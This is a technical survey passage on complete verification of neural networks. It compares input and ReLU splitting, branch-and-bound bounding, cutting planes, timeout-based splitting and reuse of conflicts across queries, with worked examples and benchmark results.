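*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a small example in which the kind of split determines whether the run ever ends. The network computes x + ReLU(y − x), which is the larger of x and y. The verifier has to show that the output never exceeds 1 when x and y are between 0 and 1.

The upper line gives ReLU(y − x) ≤ (y − x + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2, or 1.5 at the corner where both inputs are 1. Input splitting shrinks the region around that corner, but a square of side w there still has an upper bound of 1 + w/2. This is above 1 for every positive w, so the run never finishes. ReLU splitting needs only two cases. If the neuron is inactive, the output is x, and if it is active, the output is x + (y − x) = y. Both are at most 1.

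The example relies on a limit equal to the true maximum. With a limit of 1.01, halving each side six times is enough. Input splitting fails to reach a verdict only when there is no slack between the limit and the true maximum, and in practice the number of regions is a bigger problem. Halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2ᵈ boxes. ReLU splitting produces at most 2ᵏ cases, where k is the number of neurons that can change state somewhere in the input set. For a small change to an image, k may be far below the total number of neurons, and it doesn't grow just because the image has more pixels.

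Input splitting has an advantage when a network has few inputs. A smaller box tightens the limits l and u in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron may do nothing for the layers before it. Bunel and colleagues compared simple versions of both kinds of splitting on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and found little difference. For large convolutional networks they recommend ReLU splitting, partly because choosing a split takes less computation. Their best input-splitting rule tries a cut along every input dimension, while their ReLU rule scores all candidate neurons in a single backward pass.

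ReLU splitting produces finitely many cases, but it is guaranteed to reach a verdict only if the bound for each case uses the neuron signs that define that case. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason. For example, let m(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0.1 = |x| + 0.1 on [−1, 1]. In the case where ReLU(x) is active and ReLU(−x) is inactive, the formula becomes x + 0.1. This case covers only x ≥ 0, but plain bound propagation minimises over the whole interval and returns −0.9. Further splitting cannot improve this bound because both neurons already have fixed states.

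Xu and colleagues pass such leftover cases to a linear program, which includes the condition x ≥ 0 and returns 0.1. The later α,β-CROWN builds the conditions into bound propagation by subtracting β·x from the formula, where β ≥ 0 is adjustable. The subtraction cannot raise the value where x ≥ 0, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1, the formula becomes 0.1.

The two kinds of splitting also leave different information when a run stops. A closed input box gives a guarantee over ranges of inputs, such as "for every distance, angle and speed within these ranges, the advisory is correct". Its volume is the product of its side lengths. A closed ReLU case gives a guarantee for all inputs that make, say, neuron 17 active and neuron 40 inactive. A user can check whether it covers a particular input by running the network and looking at those two neurons.

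It is much harder to tell how much of the input set a ReLU case covers. If the neurons are in the first layer, the case is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and computing the exact volume of a polytope is hard in many dimensions. For deeper neurons, the shape may not be connected. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(|x| − 0.5), with |x| coming from the previous layer, is active on two separate intervals. Other cases contain no inputs. So a run that has closed 90% of its ReLU cases may have covered nearly all of the input set or almost none of it.

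DCut, a tool by Hjort and Rezine, uses neurons to choose the cuts but keeps every region a plain set of inputs. It uses a chosen neuron's linear bounds to cut the input set into up to three parts: where the lower bound proves the neuron active, where the upper bound proves it inactive, and where its state is still open. Linear inequalities on the inputs describe each part. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer regions than ReluVal, an input-splitting verifier from 2018, in 93.5% of instances. In one instance, DCut closed 64 regions and ReluVal closed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of instances, because it must solve linear programs to find the limits of each part.

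A verifier can also shrink a region without splitting it. With the flat limit from Reluplex, the first bound in the opening example was m(x) ≥ x − 0.7. This proves that every input above 0.7 is safe, so only [−1, 0.7] remains. On that interval ReLU(x) is at most 0.7, so the bound becomes x − 0.1 and every input above 0.1 is also safe. On [−1, 0.1] the bound is x + 1.1, which is always positive there. Three checks therefore prove the property, even with this weak relaxation.

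*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) applies the same idea to many inputs. Its tool represents the input set and the enclosure of the outputs with the same variables, so it can translate the condition "the output is unsafe" into linear constraints on the inputs. It discards all inputs that violate these constraints and computes a tighter enclosure for the rest. If it can neither prove a region safe nor find a counterexample in it, it splits the region and shrinks the parts in the same way. *Clip-and-Verify* also shrinks input regions this way, on a graphics processor.

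### Fewer regions or cheaper ones

The running time is the number of regions multiplied by the time per region. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of regions but increases the time spent on each, so its net effect has to be measured experimentally.

The ACAS Xu results of Bunel and colleagues show the gain from tighter bounds, though they are now mainly of historical interest. With a limit of two hours per property, Reluplex settled 149 of 188 properties (79.26%). The best new variant settled 185 (98.40%) with a limit of one hour, and it matched Reluplex's score in about a hundredth of the time. It splits the input dimension expected to improve the lower bound most.

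On a subset of 20 properties, this variant took 1.81 seconds per region, about six times Reluplex's 0.30 seconds, but it was faster overall because it needed far fewer regions. It spent part of the extra time recomputing l and u for every neuron in each new region, and Bunel and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this step. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Reluplex used the free linear-programming solver GLPK, while the new variants used Gurobi, a commercial solver that may be faster.

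Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and used as little computation as possible on each region. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound hundreds of regions at once. They tested their verifier on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared it with BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting verifier of Bunel and colleagues, which solves a linear program for every region. Both verifiers used the same rule to choose which neurons to split, and each query had a one-hour limit.

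| Test set | Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, hard queries | BaBSR | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% |
| Base network, hard queries | Xu and colleagues | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% |
| Wide network | BaBSR | 3,326 s | 455 | 50.3% |
| Wide network | Xu and colleagues | 375 s | 53,481 | 8.5% |
| Deep network | BaBSR | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% |
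| Deep network | Xu and colleagues | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

On the hard queries, the new verifier explored about 50 times as many branches in less than a quarter of the time. The choice of relaxation explains only part of this improvement. A different bounding method for graphics processors, also from 2020, took 628 seconds on the same queries, slightly less than Xu and colleagues' 634 seconds, but it was clearly slower on the deep network, at 230 seconds.

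Large batches are now routine. MathWorks lists a batch size of 1,000 for running α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. Batching hardly affects the ability to stop at any time. L and U change only when a batch is complete, and if the run stops mid-batch, the regions in that batch keep their parents' bounds.

More recent work again spends extra time on tighter bounds, but tries to do so only where it helps. Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of closed regions. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) turn closed regions into constraints for the remaining ones. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN.

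Let zᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Then every counterexample, if there is one, has at least one of them active:

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

Such an inequality is a cutting plane, or cut. It removes part of the relaxed problem without removing any counterexample. In general, if the verifier has closed a case with a set A of active neurons and a set B of inactive ones, the sum of zᵢ over A minus the sum of zᵢ over B is at most |A| − 1.

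This cut has no effect in the search that produced it, because all the other cases already have neuron 1 or neuron 3 active and so satisfy the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the neurons that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If the inactive state of neuron 3 is enough on its own, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which also rules out inputs in the branch where neuron 1 is active. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several small search trees with different splits, because a cut from one tree can close cases in another.

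The table gives the number of verified instances on three benchmark sets from the verification competition. In the second column, the cuts come from a general mixed-integer solver. The last column gives the highest number any verifier could reach.

| Benchmark set | No cuts | Mixed-integer cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21-2022 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
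| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On cifar100 and tinyimagenet, where networks have millions of parameters, the general solver's cuts didn't help, and those of BICCOS added about 5%. The gain was larger on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images verified with a 200-second limit rose from 47.5% without cuts to 54.5%, out of a possible 65%.

Bounding several neurons together also tightens the relaxation. Consider the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs add up to at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If each ReLU is bounded separately, the upper lines (x + y + 2)/2 and (x − y + 2)/2 add up to x + 2, which can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is only −0.5. ReLU splitting takes five checks to prove that the margin is positive, but adding the joint constraint ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 2 proves it in one.

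Computing such constraints for all neurons takes a long time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, which they choose with a rule adapted from ReLU splitting. To find each constraint, their method tries every combination of the chosen neurons' states and keeps the weakest resulting limit. A split requires the same work, but this method leaves one region with an extra constraint instead of several regions.

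Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and tested it on 344 robustness queries for small digit classifiers, with a limit of just under four hours each. Marabou alone solved 202 queries. With joint constraints for a few neurons, it solved 301, and the average time on solved queries fell from 751 to 619 seconds. Nearly two-thirds of the increase in solved queries came from one network, where the number rose from 33 to 98. Many easy queries became slower. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, Marabou solved only 94 queries. They compute the joint constraints only before the first split, since repeating the computation in every region would take too long.

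### What a stopped run holds, and what the user gets

When the time limit interrupts a branch-and-bound run, the verifier may have the following in memory:

| Information | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Closed input boxes | The property holds at every input in them |
| Closed ReLU cases | The property holds at every input with those neuron states |
| L | No input has a margin below L |
| U | At least one input has a margin of U |
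| Open regions | Any counterexample lies in one of them |

A counterexample is missing from the table because finding one ends the run with a verdict.

The list of open regions is the most useful of these, because it determines all the others except U. Verifiers usually drop closed regions to save memory, but everything outside the open regions is proved safe, so with input splitting the certified share is 1 minus the share of the input set that the open boxes occupy. L is the smallest bound on the list, since closed regions have positive bounds and open ones do not.

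Cuts and discarded inputs slightly change the meaning of the bounds. Once a verifier has excluded some inputs as safe, it computes bounds only for inputs that might still be unsafe. A negative L is still valid for the whole input set, because the margin is positive at every excluded input. A positive L still proves the property, but the smallest margin may be lower than L because it may occur at an excluded input.

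Little of this information reaches the user. CTRAIN, a third-party library that can call α,β-CROWN, returns the running time and a result of "sat", "unsat" or "timeout/unknown". The last line of Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode for BICCOS returns "UNSAT" if no open subproblems are left and "Unknown" otherwise. The program has the open subproblems in memory at that moment but does not return them.

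Marabou's Python documentation describes a function that returns a set of variable values and solver performance statistics. The values are a counterexample if there is one, and the set is empty if the answer is UNSAT. The 2026 *Marabou Tutorial* calls this documentation outdated. The tutorial also lists an option, "--prove-unsat", for producing a proof with an UNSAT verdict, but a run that times out never reaches that verdict.

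None of these interfaces returns L or a list of regions after a timeout. Saving the open regions would take only a small change to the source code, which is public for BICCOS. Without that change, a user who wants partial results has to divide the input set into boxes beforehand and run the verifier on each one, so that every "unsat" covers a known box.

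## One long run or many short ones (2020 onward)

Dividing the input set in advance is difficult because nobody knows where the hard regions are. Runs time out on parts that are too large, but making the parts smaller increases the number of runs. Several methods since 2020 choose the parts during verification, based on how earlier attempts went. Whether this takes less time than one long run depends mainly on how much easier the parts are to verify than the whole, and on how much work the failed attempts waste.

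### Splitting on timeout

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe a procedure called split-and-conquer. (The first author is Haoze Wu, not the Wu of DeepGame.) It runs an ordinary complete verifier, but gives each attempt a short time limit:

1. Take a query from the queue and run the verifier on it for at most t seconds.
2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, report it and stop.
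3. If the verifier proves the query safe, go on to the next one.
4. If the attempt times out, split the query into N parts and add them to the queue, each with a limit of F·t seconds.

If the queue empties, the property holds. In the simplest version, the queue starts with the whole query. Wu and colleagues instead start with one part per processor, so that no processor is idle. They split each query that times out into four and multiply the time limit by 1.5.

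Once every part has finished, the verdict is the same as that of a single run if the verifier is sound and complete and the parts together cover exactly the original query.

Parts that have been proved stay proved even if others don't finish. Suppose the procedure has divided a box into 16 equal boxes and proved 14 of them when the user stops it. Then 87.5% of the original box is certified, and any counterexample lies in the other two boxes. The verdict on the whole query is still "unknown". The published pseudocode returns only SAT or UNSAT, so the user has to add a line that saves the finished parts.

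A timed-out attempt contributes nothing to the verdict. Wu and colleagues show that, on a safe query, fewer than 1/N of the attempts time out. The attempts form a tree in which each timed-out attempt has N children, so a tree with T timeouts has N·T + 1 attempts, counting the first one, and T/(N·T + 1) is less than 1/N.

This limits the number of wasted attempts but not the wasted time. Suppose the first attempt times out after 5 seconds, and the two halves of the problem are then solved in 0.1 seconds each. Only one attempt in three has failed, but it took 5 of the 5.2 seconds.

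### What the failed attempts cost

Elsaleh and colleagues started with a limit of 5 seconds. Each time a query timed out, they split it in two and multiplied the limit by 1.5. Level k has up to 2ᵏ parts, each with a limit of 5·1.5ᵏ seconds, so it takes 5·3ᵏ seconds on one machine if every attempt times out.

| Level | Parts | Limit per part | Time for the level | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
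| 0 | 1 | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 4 | 11.3 s | 45 s | 65 s |
| 3 | 8 | 16.9 s | 135 s | 200 s |
| 4 | 16 | 25.3 s | 405 s | 605 s |
| 5 | 32 | 38.0 s | 1,215 s | 1,820 s |

After half an hour, this procedure still has no verdict and no proved region, and its longest uninterrupted attempt has lasted 38 seconds. A single run that needed 60 seconds would have finished long before.

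How likely this is depends on how much easier a query becomes when it is halved. Suppose a safe query takes 600 seconds as a single run and every split has the same effect on difficulty. The last column applies when there are enough machines to work on all the parts of a level at once.

| Time for each half, compared with the whole | First level at which the parts finish | Total time on one machine | Elapsed time on many machines |
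|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 140 s | 33 s |
| One half | 5 | 1,205 s | 85 s |
| The same | 12 | 44 days | 31 min |

In the first row, the two halves together take half as long as the whole, so splitting soon makes up for the time lost on failed attempts. In the second row, splitting leaves the total work unchanged, so one long run is faster on a single machine. With 32 machines, the procedure still uses 1,205 seconds of computing time but reaches a verdict in 85 seconds. In the third row, splitting doesn't help, and one long run is faster even than splitting across 4,096 machines.

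Real queries can be as bad as the third row. Wu and colleagues observed that, for many possible splits, at least one part took about as long as the original query, or longer, so the choice of split matters a great deal. When the parts run in parallel, the balance between them matters too. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but on two machines the first split takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

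To find balanced splits, they compute a score called polarity for each neuron. For a neuron whose value before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the polarity is (l + u)/(u − l). If it is near 1, nearly the whole range is on the active side, so the inactive case is probably easy and the active case almost as hard as the original problem. They consider only the first 5% of undecided neurons, because fixing an early neuron tightens the bounds on more later neurons, and split on the one with polarity closest to 0.

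The verifier uses very short runs as a preprocessing step for lopsided neurons. For each one, it spends up to 2 seconds trying to prove that no counterexample has the neuron in its less likely state. If it succeeds, it fixes the neuron in the other state for the rest of the search. If the attempt times out, the verifier leaves the neuron's state open and moves on to the next one. In a separate test, these attempts took more time than they saved once the limit per neuron went above 8 seconds.

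The main experiments compared a single run of Marabou on one core with split-and-conquer on eight cores. Each query had a one-hour limit. TinyTaxiNet is a pair of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The table shows the number of queries proved safe.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Single run, 1 core | Input splitting, 8 cores | ReLU splitting, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
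| ACAS Xu | 5 | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 141 | 110 | 147 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 140 | 78 | 181 |

On the two image benchmarks, input splitting proved far fewer queries than the single run, even though it used eight times as many cores. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely changes the problem, so these queries behave like the third row of the previous table. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version of the tool that uses input splitting by default only for networks with up to ten inputs, presumably for this reason. That version can also use parallel machines without splitting, by running the same query on each with a different random seed.

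Where splitting did better than the single run, it used eight times the computing power. The experiment therefore shows that split-and-conquer makes good use of extra cores, but not that it reduces the total computation. A further test ran five of the hardest safe ACAS Xu queries on up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell in proportion to the number of workers up to more than a hundred, and levelled off only when it was down to a few minutes.

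Short attempts are sometimes enough. Neurify, a verifier that splits the input box early and spends little time on each region, proved 133 ACAS Xu queries safe in a total of 1,438 seconds, while the best version of split-and-conquer took 53,717 seconds to prove 131. But that version solved more queries across all three benchmarks, 574 compared with Neurify's 533. Neurify solved few queries after the first 1,500 seconds, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it had too many regions by then.

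### Predicting the size of the next step

Verifiers that split on timeout find a suitable region size by first timing out on larger regions. VeeP, a 2022 tool, predicts the size instead. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen designed it in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* for changes such as brightness, contrast or hue, which affect every pixel of an image.

A brightness query has only one input, the amount δ by which the image gets brighter. The smallest box around all the brighter versions would also contain images in which each pixel changes independently, and the network may misclassify many of those. VeeP therefore adds a layer in front of the network that turns δ into an image. It then has to prove that the label stays the same for every δ from 0 to some target, and splitting this range works well because it has just one dimension.

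VeeP starts at the original image and moves outward. At each step, it chooses a length, uses the bound-propagation tool GPUPoly to try to verify the next stretch of that length, and moves on if the proof succeeds. If a step is too long, the proof fails and the time spent on it is wasted, but taking very short steps makes the run slow.

VeeP fits two curves to its recent steps. The first predicts the lower bound on the margin for a step of length δ:

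S(δ) = a + b·exp(c·δ).

The second predicts the speed, meaning the length proved per second:

V(δ) = p·δ·exp(−q·δ), with q ≥ 0.

Speed at first increases with step length, but longer steps trigger more refinement inside GPUPoly and so take longer to check. The speed curve peaks at δ = 1/q. VeeP chooses this length if S predicts a positive margin there, and otherwise chooses the longest step for which S is positive. S has three unknowns, and VeeP fits it to the results of the two most recent steps and the margin at the current position, which takes one run of the network to compute.

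In one example from the paper, the target for an ImageNet photograph was a brightness change of 0.2. VeeP began with preset steps of 0.0001 and 0.001, which gave lower bounds on the margin of 1.50 and 1.38. It used these results to predict a step of 0.0028. The proof succeeded with a bound of 0.01, so a slightly longer step would have failed. The next predicted step was 0.0025. At that pace, the whole range takes about 80 steps.

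A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because GPUPoly still has to prove every step. When a step fails, VeeP tries a shorter one. It stops when a step of 0.00001 fails and assumes that a counterexample lies just ahead. This isn't proved, since GPUPoly is incomplete and may fail on a safe stretch. The proved range is valid in any case, and it is easy to use after an early stop because it has no gaps. For example, VeeP might prove that any brightening up to 0.15 leaves the label unchanged.

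Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with two earlier ways of splitting a range. Branch and bound starts with the full range and halves it after each failure, while uniform splitting cuts it into equal pieces of a size fixed in advance. For each image, they set the target at the nearest counterexample that a grid search could find, so no method could prove much beyond it. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP proved an average of 96% of the range up to the target in 29 minutes. Branch and bound proved 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting proved 73% in 62 minutes. One of the 14 settings in these averages, brightness and contrast together on a residual network, had a limit of three hours on eight graphics processors.

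The averages cover very different cases:

| Network and feature | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional, brightness | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min | 98% in 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, saturation | 98% in 5.6 min | 100% in 21 min | 96% in 69 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |

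On easy queries, every method gets close to the target, and VeeP's only advantage is speed. On hard queries, branch and bound spends most of its time on ranges that are too long to prove, so it proves little before the deadline. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical procedure that knows the best length for every step in advance.

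VeeP handles at most two features at a time. With two, it covers the area with squares, so the number of steps grows quickly. Its predictions also depend on neighbouring steps behaving alike, which is plausible when a single feature changes an image gradually, but nothing comparable is available when 784 pixels vary independently.

### Keeping conflicts from earlier runs

After a failed attempt, VeeP keeps only two or three measurements and split-and-conquer keeps nothing, even though a run that times out may have closed hundreds of ReLU cases. Elsaleh and colleagues save these cases and use them in later queries on the same network.

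They call a closed case a conflict. It is a set of neuron states that no counterexample can have. If the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are both active, the conflict is {1 active, 2 active}. In logical form, this becomes a conflict clause:

(neuron 1 is inactive) or (neuron 2 is inactive).

The conflict only means that any counterexample satisfies the clause. Many safe inputs may still make both neurons active. BICCOS turns the same information into an inequality, but uses it within a single query.

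A conflict is valid in a later query if that query refines the earlier one, meaning that both use the same network and the new input set and set of bad outputs are subsets of the old ones. To prove this, suppose the new query had a counterexample with the forbidden neuron states. Its input would also be in the old input set and its output would also be in the old set of bad outputs, so it would be a counterexample to the old query with the same neuron states, which the verifier had ruled out.

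A conflict learned on one input region may not hold on a larger one. Let the margin be m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. If the neuron is active, the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier records the conflict {active}. This conflict still holds on the smaller interval [0, 0.5], but not on [−1, 2], where x = 1.8 makes the neuron active and gives a margin of −0.3. A verifier that kept the conflict on [−1, 2] would skip the active case and wrongly report that the property holds. Conflicts also become invalid when the weights change, which requires other methods.

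A long series of runs can produce many conflicts, so the tool passes them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. The solver, CaDiCaL, works only with neuron states and does not use weights or bounds. At every node of the search, the verifier first tries ordinary bound propagation. If this is inconclusive, it uses the SAT solver to check whether the neuron states fixed so far are compatible with the inherited clauses.

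Suppose the inherited conflicts are {1 active, 2 active} and {1 active, 2 inactive, 3 active}, and the search has just fixed neuron 1 as active. The first conflict forces neuron 2 to be inactive, and the second then forces neuron 3 to be inactive. The verifier adds both as constraints, which tightens its bounds without a split. If the search had already fixed neuron 3 as active, the two conflicts would rule out both states of neuron 2, and the verifier could close the whole branch. Both steps are sound because any counterexample in the branch must satisfy the derived constraints.

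When a box times out and the procedure splits it, the search on each half starts with the conflicts found in the failed attempt, so the time spent on that attempt is no longer entirely wasted.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on queries from a spacecraft docking problem. One neural network controls the spacecraft, and a second, called a Lyapunov certificate, is meant to prove that the craft reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. Training alternates with verification, and each counterexample goes back into the training data. This process produced 680 queries. Marabou solved 189 of them at the first attempt, which left nothing to reuse, so the comparison covers the other 491. Each query had an overall limit of 1,200 seconds.

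| | Average time | Solved, out of 491 |
|---|---|---|
| Without conflict reuse | 84.1 s | 489 |
| With conflict reuse | 43.9 s | 491 |

The average time fell by almost half. Including the 189 easy queries would barely change the ratio, since each took at most 5 seconds. Surprisingly few conflicts were involved. On average, 7.9 were recorded, and they closed a branch or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times. A few such cases may be enough to explain the speedup, because a branch near the top of the search tree can contain much of the remaining work. The tool also keeps the encoded network in memory between queries, and the experiments don't isolate that effect.

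The tool records every neuron state on the path to a closed case, including states the proof didn't need. These extra states make the recorded conflicts longer, and longer conflicts apply less often. BICCOS shortens its conflicts, but Elsaleh and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Bracketing the robustness radius

DeepGame used two separate searches to bound an image's safe radius, which Elsaleh and colleagues call the robustness radius. A complete verifier can bound it with a series of ordinary queries, each testing whether the label is the same everywhere within some radius ε.

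The search keeps a bracket between the largest radius proved safe and the distance of the closest counterexample found. A proof at radius ε raises the lower end to ε. A counterexample lowers the upper end to its distance from the image, which may be less than ε. A timeout moves neither end because it provides neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A simple bisection would be stuck after a timeout, since it would have to repeat the same query. Elsaleh and colleagues instead try a radius closer to one end of the bracket, and alternate between the two ends if the timeouts continue. Small radii are easier to prove safe, and large ones are more likely to contain a counterexample that is easy to find, so the queries near the middle tend to be the hardest. Here is how a run might go if it starts from a bracket of 0 to 0.1:

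| Radius tried | Result | Bracket afterwards | Conflicts inherited from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | timeout | 0 to 0.1 | none |
| 0.025 | safe | 0.025 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.0625 | counterexample at distance 0.058 | 0.025 to 0.058 | none |
| 0.0415 | timeout | 0.025 to 0.058 | 0.05 and 0.0625 |

If the user stops here, the radius is certain to lie between 0.025 and 0.058. Further queries never widen this interval, so the procedure is anytime even though each query returns only a verdict or a timeout.

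The last column follows from the refinement rule. The inputs within 0.025 of the image are a subset of those within 0.05, so the second query can use conflicts from the first even though the first timed out. The third query covers a larger set than the first two, so it has no conflicts to reuse. The fourth can use conflicts from both larger radii, including the cases that the third query ruled out before it found its counterexample.

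The experiment used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a fully connected network from the verification competition. A task counted as solved when the bracket was no wider than 0.001.

| | Average time | Solved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without conflict reuse | 315.6 s | 160 |
| With conflict reuse | 233.5 s | 185 |

Conflict reuse made the radius search 1.35 times as fast, a smaller gain than with input splitting. In input splitting, every new query refines the one before it, whereas the radius search also moves to larger radii, where earlier conflicts can't be reused. On average, there were 107.4 recorded conflicts, and they closed a branch or fixed a neuron 8.2 times.

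Even with conflict reuse, 815 of the 1,000 tasks didn't reach the required precision. Each still ended with a valid bracket, but the results count them all as failures and don't report how wide the brackets were. Readers therefore can't tell a bracket of width 0.002, which would be nearly as useful as a solved task, from one that never narrowed.

### Explanations that shrink over time

A verifier can also help explain a classification by finding a set of pixels that is sufficient for it. If these pixels keep their values, the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take. The whole image is always sufficient, but a smaller set is more informative.

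The search begins with every pixel fixed and tries to free groups of them, starting with those that seem least important. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, the group stays free. If it finds a counterexample or times out, the procedure tries smaller groups. Treating a timeout this way is safe because keeping a pixel fixed can make the explanation larger than necessary but never makes it wrong. A user who stops the search early therefore has a sufficient set of pixels, though it may not be as small as possible.

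This rule is compatible with the one for the radius search, where a timeout must not count as a counterexample. The upper end of the bracket is a radius at which a counterexample exists, so setting it requires finding one. Pixels in a sufficient set only have to be enough together, so a pixel can stay fixed after a timeout even if it doesn't matter.

Conflicts carry over only after a group fails. Freeing 50 pixels instead of 100 allows fewer inputs, so the new query is a refinement of the failed one. After a success, the procedure frees another group as well, which allows inputs that the last query excluded, so the old conflicts may be false for the new query.

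Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of German traffic signs. The comparison covers only the 70 images that produced conflicts later queries could use. Conflict reuse made the explanations shrink faster, but their final sizes were almost the same, averaging 844.21 features with reuse and 848.52 without. For about the first 20 seconds, the explanations were similar in size, and the version without reuse sometimes had slightly smaller ones because it didn't spend time recording conflicts. After that, the version with reuse tended to have the smaller explanation. The benefit was modest and limited to a small share of the images, but final sizes alone would not have shown it. Comparing anytime procedures therefore requires results at several deadlines.

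FaVeX, the tool from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuses splits rather than conflicts, so it can also carry information over after a successful verification. Old conflicts may be false on the larger input set, as in the example with [−1, 2], but the old splits can still be a good starting point if the verifier computes new bounds for each case.

FaVeX can also sort features into three groups: those proved not to matter, those for which the verifier found a counterexample, and those still unknown because it timed out. The usual definition of an explanation combines the last two groups. In the paper's example, a small network for breast cancer data with nine inputs, the usual explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier found a counterexample only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two.

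The new definition marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it keep varying in later queries. This enlarges the input set, and the verifier now finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation has four features instead of three, but the user can see that 6, 8 and 9 are included because of actual counterexamples and that only 7 is undecided. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual definition marked a large part of the image as important. The counterexample pixels covered only a small part of it and outlined the change that would turn the digit into another one.

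### Dividing the network to save memory

All the methods above divide the input set or the ReLU cases, but each part still involves the whole network. For a large network, a single bound computation may not fit in memory, and then a longer time limit or a smaller region may not help. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues point out that networks are growing faster than GPU memory.

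The CoVeNN tool uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies a large system one component at a time. For a network cut in two, the verifier first proves that, for every allowed input, the values at the cut lie in some set A. It then proves that the second half satisfies the property for every value in A. Together, the two proofs cover the full network, but the verifier never has to hold both halves in memory at once.

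Choosing A is difficult. Cutting the example from the first section after its two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), leaves the margin h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.3 for the second half. If A contains every pair with h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, the second proof fails because A includes the pair (0, 1), which no input produces. Adding the condition h₂ ≤ h₁/2, which holds for every x in [−1, 1], raises the lowest margin to 0.3 and completes the proof. CoVeNN likewise refines its assumptions over several rounds until they are accurate enough.

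Duong and colleagues report that CoVeNN, which divides the network into parts, verified nearly seven times as many problems as other leading verifiers in tests on 7 networks and 140 properties. But dividing the network is less useful than dividing the input set when a run has to stop early. If the input set is divided into boxes, each proved box is a guarantee for every input in it. A proof about the first half of a network only limits the values at the cut, so it certifies no input until the proof for the second half is finished.

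## Which region to check next, and when to give up (2021 onward)

A branch-and-bound verifier usually has many open regions and must choose which one to work on next. On a safe query the choice rarely affects the total running time, because a proof has to close every region. The choice matters more on an unsafe query, where one counterexample ends the run. If time runs out, the choice also determines what the verifier has proved.

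### One tree in three orders

Suppose a verifier has to prove a safe query on the interval [0, 1] and halves every region whose lower bound on the margin is negative. It would compute these bounds:

| Width | Regions and their lower bounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1]: −4 |
| 1/2 | [0, 0.5]: −1; [0.5, 1]: −3 |
| 1/4 | [0, 0.25]: 0.5; [0.25, 0.5]: −0.4; [0.5, 0.75]: −2; [0.75, 1]: −0.5 |
| 1/8 | [0.25, 0.375]: 0.2; [0.375, 0.5]: 0.3; [0.5, 0.625]: −0.8; [0.625, 0.75]: 0.1; [0.75, 0.875]: 0.2; [0.875, 1]: 0.4 |
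| 1/16 | the two halves of [0.5, 0.625]: 0.3 and 0.2 |

The full proof takes 15 checks in any order, because the verifier must eventually split every region with a negative bound. This assumes that a region's bound and split depend only on that region. Verifiers that carry information between regions, as BICCOS does with its cuts, may finish sooner in one order than in another.

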